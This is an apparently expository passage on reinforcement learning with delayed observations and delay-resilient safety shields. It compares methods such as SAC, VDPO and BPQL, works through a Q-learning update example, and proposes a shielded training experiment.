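Lee and colleagues compared six methods on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All six build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The table gives the total reward for a two-legged running robot, averaged over a million steps of training and five runs. Without delay, SAC scored 8,608.

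| Method | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on old observations only | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC on the enlarged state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Predicting the present state | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| VDPO (imitates a policy learned without delay) | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 |
| BPQL (uses simpler value estimates) | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

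In principle, SAC on the enlarged state could learn the best possible policy at every delay, but its collapse at 20 steps shows that it would need much more experience to do so. The new method has a clear lead only at long delays. It came first in all six tasks at a delay of 20, but VDPO beat it in two of them at delays of 5 and 10.

Some delayed agents scored higher than the agent without delay. In a task with a four-legged robot, VDPO reached 4,373 at a delay of 5, while SAC without delay reached 3,279. Delay cannot raise the best achievable score, so VDPO must have learned faster or better. The scores therefore depend on the training method as well as the delay.

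### Merging states that look alike

Lee and colleagues reduce the experience needed for learning by treating two enlarged states as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the present state. They prove that in a deterministic environment, merging equivalent states loses nothing and leaves at most |S| states, however long the delay. For random environments, they prove only an upper bound on the loss.

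If the harbour master opens either gate with probability ½, the queues "ring, then wait" and "wait, then ring" give the same probabilities for the present state, but the boat outside the harbour can safely enter only with the first. A learner that merged the two would choose the same action in both cases. The limit on the loss accounts for this because it includes the difference in what happens next. A shield cannot allow such a loss, so it has to keep the queue even if the learner merges states.

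Lee and colleagues' practical algorithm uses the deterministic result as a shortcut. Once an observation arrives, the trainer has a record of the action the agent took in the previous state and what followed. It can assemble these records as if there had been no delay, train a second policy on them, and move the delayed policy closer to that one. To test the shortcut under randomness, Lee and colleagues added noise of 10% of the largest action at a delay of 10. Across five tasks, their method kept between 65% and 84% of its noise-free score, and BPQL kept between 69% and 89%.

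### Predicting the present state

A learner can also estimate the present state and act as if it had observed that state. The prediction method in the table, from Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), learns a model of the environment and applies it once for each pending action. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate, and Lee and colleagues consider this the likely reason for the method's low scores. When balancing a pole on a cart, the method scored 926 at a delay of 5, 714 at 10 and 68 at 20.

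A single prediction also leaves out unlikely events. If the gravel slides in 10% of rounds, the most likely position never includes a slide. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a filter that updates an estimate of the hidden state as observations arrive, even out of order. A worst-case shield still needs the predicted state set, even when the probability estimates are good.

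### Correcting stored experience

Many learning algorithms reuse stored experience, but the actions in it come from older versions of the policy and no longer match what the agent would do now. Ramstedt and colleagues found that delay makes part of this problem easy to fix.

Suppose the delay is two rounds. When the agent chooses an action, the next two observations to arrive show the results of actions that were already pending, so the new choice cannot affect them. The trainer can therefore take a stored piece of experience two rounds long, replace the actions the agent chose during it with those the current policy would choose, and leave the observations and rewards unchanged. Ramstedt and colleagues prove that the result has the same probabilities as fresh experience with the current policy. This stops working at the third observation, because that observation depends on the first replaced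 action.

When delays vary, the permitted length varies too, so the enlarged state also records the current delay. Ramstedt and colleagues built this correction into an algorithm called Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic. They report that it performed much better on simulated robots than SAC with the same enlarged state, using six runs per experiment.

More recent research often simplifies random delay instead of modelling it. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* turns a random delay with a known maximum into a constant one, so that methods for constant delay apply. A delay-resilient shield that holds early observations back does the same. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) also treats a varying delay as its maximum. Its agent learns from records collected without delay, so it needs no new trials.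 The method combines old states and later actions from these records into enlarged states.

Those records may contain actions that only an agent with current observations could safely take, such as the rover's repeated advances from 4 m. Before training an agent that will run under a delay-resilient shield, the trainer should check the records against the shield's table and discard the parts it forbids.

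### What a shield adds during training

None of these methods keeps the agent safe while it learns. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) rates the safety guarantees of enlarged states, networks with memory, prediction and training on varied delays as "None", and gives "Strong" only to methods designed for safe learning. That category includes filters that check every action, but also methods that limit the average cost of violations, which allow a high cost in some runs. The survey's discussion of safe learning under delay does not cover delay-resilient shields.

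A delay-resilient shield already stores most of what the learner needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the learner both the environment's state and the shield's internal state as input. For a delay-resilient shield, the internal state is the queue of pending actions, so the two inputs together form the enlarged state. The learner only has to add whatever the shield's model leaves out, such as the position of the treasure.

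The shield and the learner may describe actions differently. The shield's table needs a small, finite set of actions, whereas most recent research on learning with delay uses continuous ones. If a car's learner chooses an exact brake pressure, the shield has to assign it to a category and account for every pressure in that category. The learner should still store the exact pressure, because it predicts the car's motion better than the category does.

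A pre-shield also prevents the agent from trying unsafe actions, so its value estimates for them keep their arbitrary starting values. When the trainer calculates the best value of the next situation, it must compare only the actions that the shield allows there. Otherwise, a high starting value for a forbidden action could permanently distort what the agent learns.

When observations arrive without delay, restricting the agent's choice of actions can help it learn a great deal. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid while an opponent patrolled it. The agents under a pre-shield quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent reliably, and their rewards stayed low. In a second grid, with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but continued to slip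 into the lava throughout training.

Delay could weaken this benefit, because a delay-resilient shield forbids more actions and leaves the agent less to explore. Such a shield may also conflict with methods that train an agent to copy a policy learned without delay. For example, a rover trained to imitate a rover with current observations would keep proposing to advance from 4 m, and the shield would have to block that move nearly every time.

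### An update that goes wrong

Suppose the rover has a post-shield and earns one point for each round that ends at 3 m, where an instrument works best. Its observations are one round old. The newest observation shows 3 m, and the rover's pending action is to stay. The rover may now be at 2 m, so the only safe action is to back up. The agent proposes to stay, and the shield sends "back up" instead. The next observation again shows 3 m, and the agent receives one point.

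The learner now updates an estimate with the usual rule of Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The rule moves the old estimate halfway towards a target, which is the reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the new situation. The learner's estimates in the old situation are all 4. Its best estimate is 6 in the situation "3 m observed, back up pending" and 4 in "3 m observed, stay pending".

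| Queue records | Update credits | Target | Estimate that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| back up | back up | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | back up, from 4 to 5.2 |
| back up | stay | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | stay, from 4 to 5.2 |
| stay | stay | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | stay, from 4 to 4.3 |

The first row is correct. The reward in this update comes from a round in which the rover carried out an earlier action. So far, the new action appears only as the last entry in the queue. If that entry is wrong, the learner cannot connect the action with its results.

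In the second row, the agent credits staying with the result of backing up. The estimate is usable as long as this shield is in place, because a proposal to stay does lead to backing up. But the agent will keep proposing to stay, and the shield will keep intervening. If the trainer later removes the shield, the agent may stay at 2 m and end up over the edge.

The third row is worse because the learner's input no longer describes its situation. "3 m observed, stay pending" now sometimes means that the rover is staying and sometimes that the shield has made it back up. In the first case the rover may be at 2 m and has to back up, while in the second it is at least 3 m from the edge and is also allowed to stay. The learner again cannot predict what happens next from its observation, which is the problem the queue was meant to solve.

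The error also affects methods that predict the present state. If the gravel holds while the rover backs up, the next observation shows 4 m. A learner that recorded "stay" will learn that a rover can move away from the edge by standing still, so its later predictions will be too optimistic. A network with memory has the same problem, since it normally receives the previous action as an input. The shield remains safe in all these cases, provided its own queue records the actions actually sent.

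When the trainer corrects stored experience by replacing old actions with the current policy's choices, it also has to pass each new choice through the shield, using the queue as it stands after the earlier replacements. Otherwise, the corrected experience would contain actions that the shield does not allow. The check needs only a table lookup.

A pre-shield is the simpler choice for a first experiment because it avoids any mismatch between proposed and executed actions, and because software for masking actions already exists.

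### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to train a learner under a delay-resilient shield. Searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found none, and the closest experiments each lack part of this combination.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues used scripted agents in both their driving and treasure tests, and *Towards Responsible AI* kept the scripted robot when it added pre-shields.

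Narasimhan and colleagues used learned controllers in their two simulations, including one trained by tabular Q-learning in the gridworld. Neither controller accounted for the delay, and they added the shield only after training. Their model car received speed commands calculated to be as fast as possible, and they do not describe its controller as learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) is the closest study that involves learning. Its agents saw only part of the current state and trained under a shield that accounted for this. They never broke the safety rule, unlike the agents without a shield. They learned faster when they received the output of a state estimator instead of the raw observations, which suggests that a delayed learner would also benefit from receiving the shield's queue. In another test, the shield acted with a probability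 that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents then sometimes broke the rule, but considerably less than agents that had never had a shield.

| Experiment | Delay in steps | Agent | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | 0 to 3 | scripted | yes |
| Narasimhan and colleagues, simulations | 0 to 3 | learned without delay | added after training |
| Pranger and Könighofer | none | learning | during training |
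| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* | none, but a partial view | learning | during training |
| Lee and colleagues | 5, 10 and 20 | learning | none |

Researchers have built shields of this kind only for delays far shorter than those in the last row. With the robot's 25 actions, a delay of five rounds gives almost 10 million possible queues. The methods that do best at a delay of 20 may therefore offer little advantage over a plain enlarged state at the delays a shield can currently handle.

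### The missing experiment

The treasure grid would be a good place to start. It already has shields for delays of 0 to 3 rounds and scores from a scripted robot for comparison, and the shield's model matches the grid exactly. A neural network would replace the script and earn one point per treasure. A collision would end the play, so unshielded agents would also have a reason to avoid the kid.

At each delay, the experiment should compare learners trained with

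- no shield,
- an ordinary shield that treats the old observation as current,
- an ordinary shield that uses the pending actions to update the robot's own position but not the kid's,
- a delay-resilient pre-shield, and
- a delay-resilient post-shield, once recording the executed actions and once the proposed ones.

Another group would train without delay or a shield and receive the delay-resilient shield afterwards, as in the network study. Each learner should run both with and without the pending actions in its input. One more group would have current observations under a delayed shield, to separate the performance lost to the shield's caution from the performance lost to the agent's outdated observations.

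Much of the software is available. Ramstedt and colleagues published a program that adds delay to standard learning environments, and Pranger and Könighofer published one that adds a shield. The delay has to go between the environment and the shield. Otherwise, the shield would receive current states, and the experiment would test an ordinary shield under ideal conditions. The shield program would also have to look up the queue along with the observation.

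The main measures would be collisions during and after training, counted separately, treasures per 2,000 rounds, interventions, and the training needed to reach a given score. Each group needs at least ten independent training runs, with the spread reported. The tests should include both a worst-case kid and one that moves partly at random, because an unshielded learner may avoid the random one almost perfectly and still lose to an opponent that exploits its habits.

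The delay-resilient shields should prevent all collisions, so even one would point to a programming error. It is less clear how many treasures a learner would lose under these shields. With a delay of three rounds, the scripted robot lost more than a third of its treasures. A learner could recover part of that loss by finding routes the shield rarely blocks, or the restrictions could leave it too little experience to learn from.
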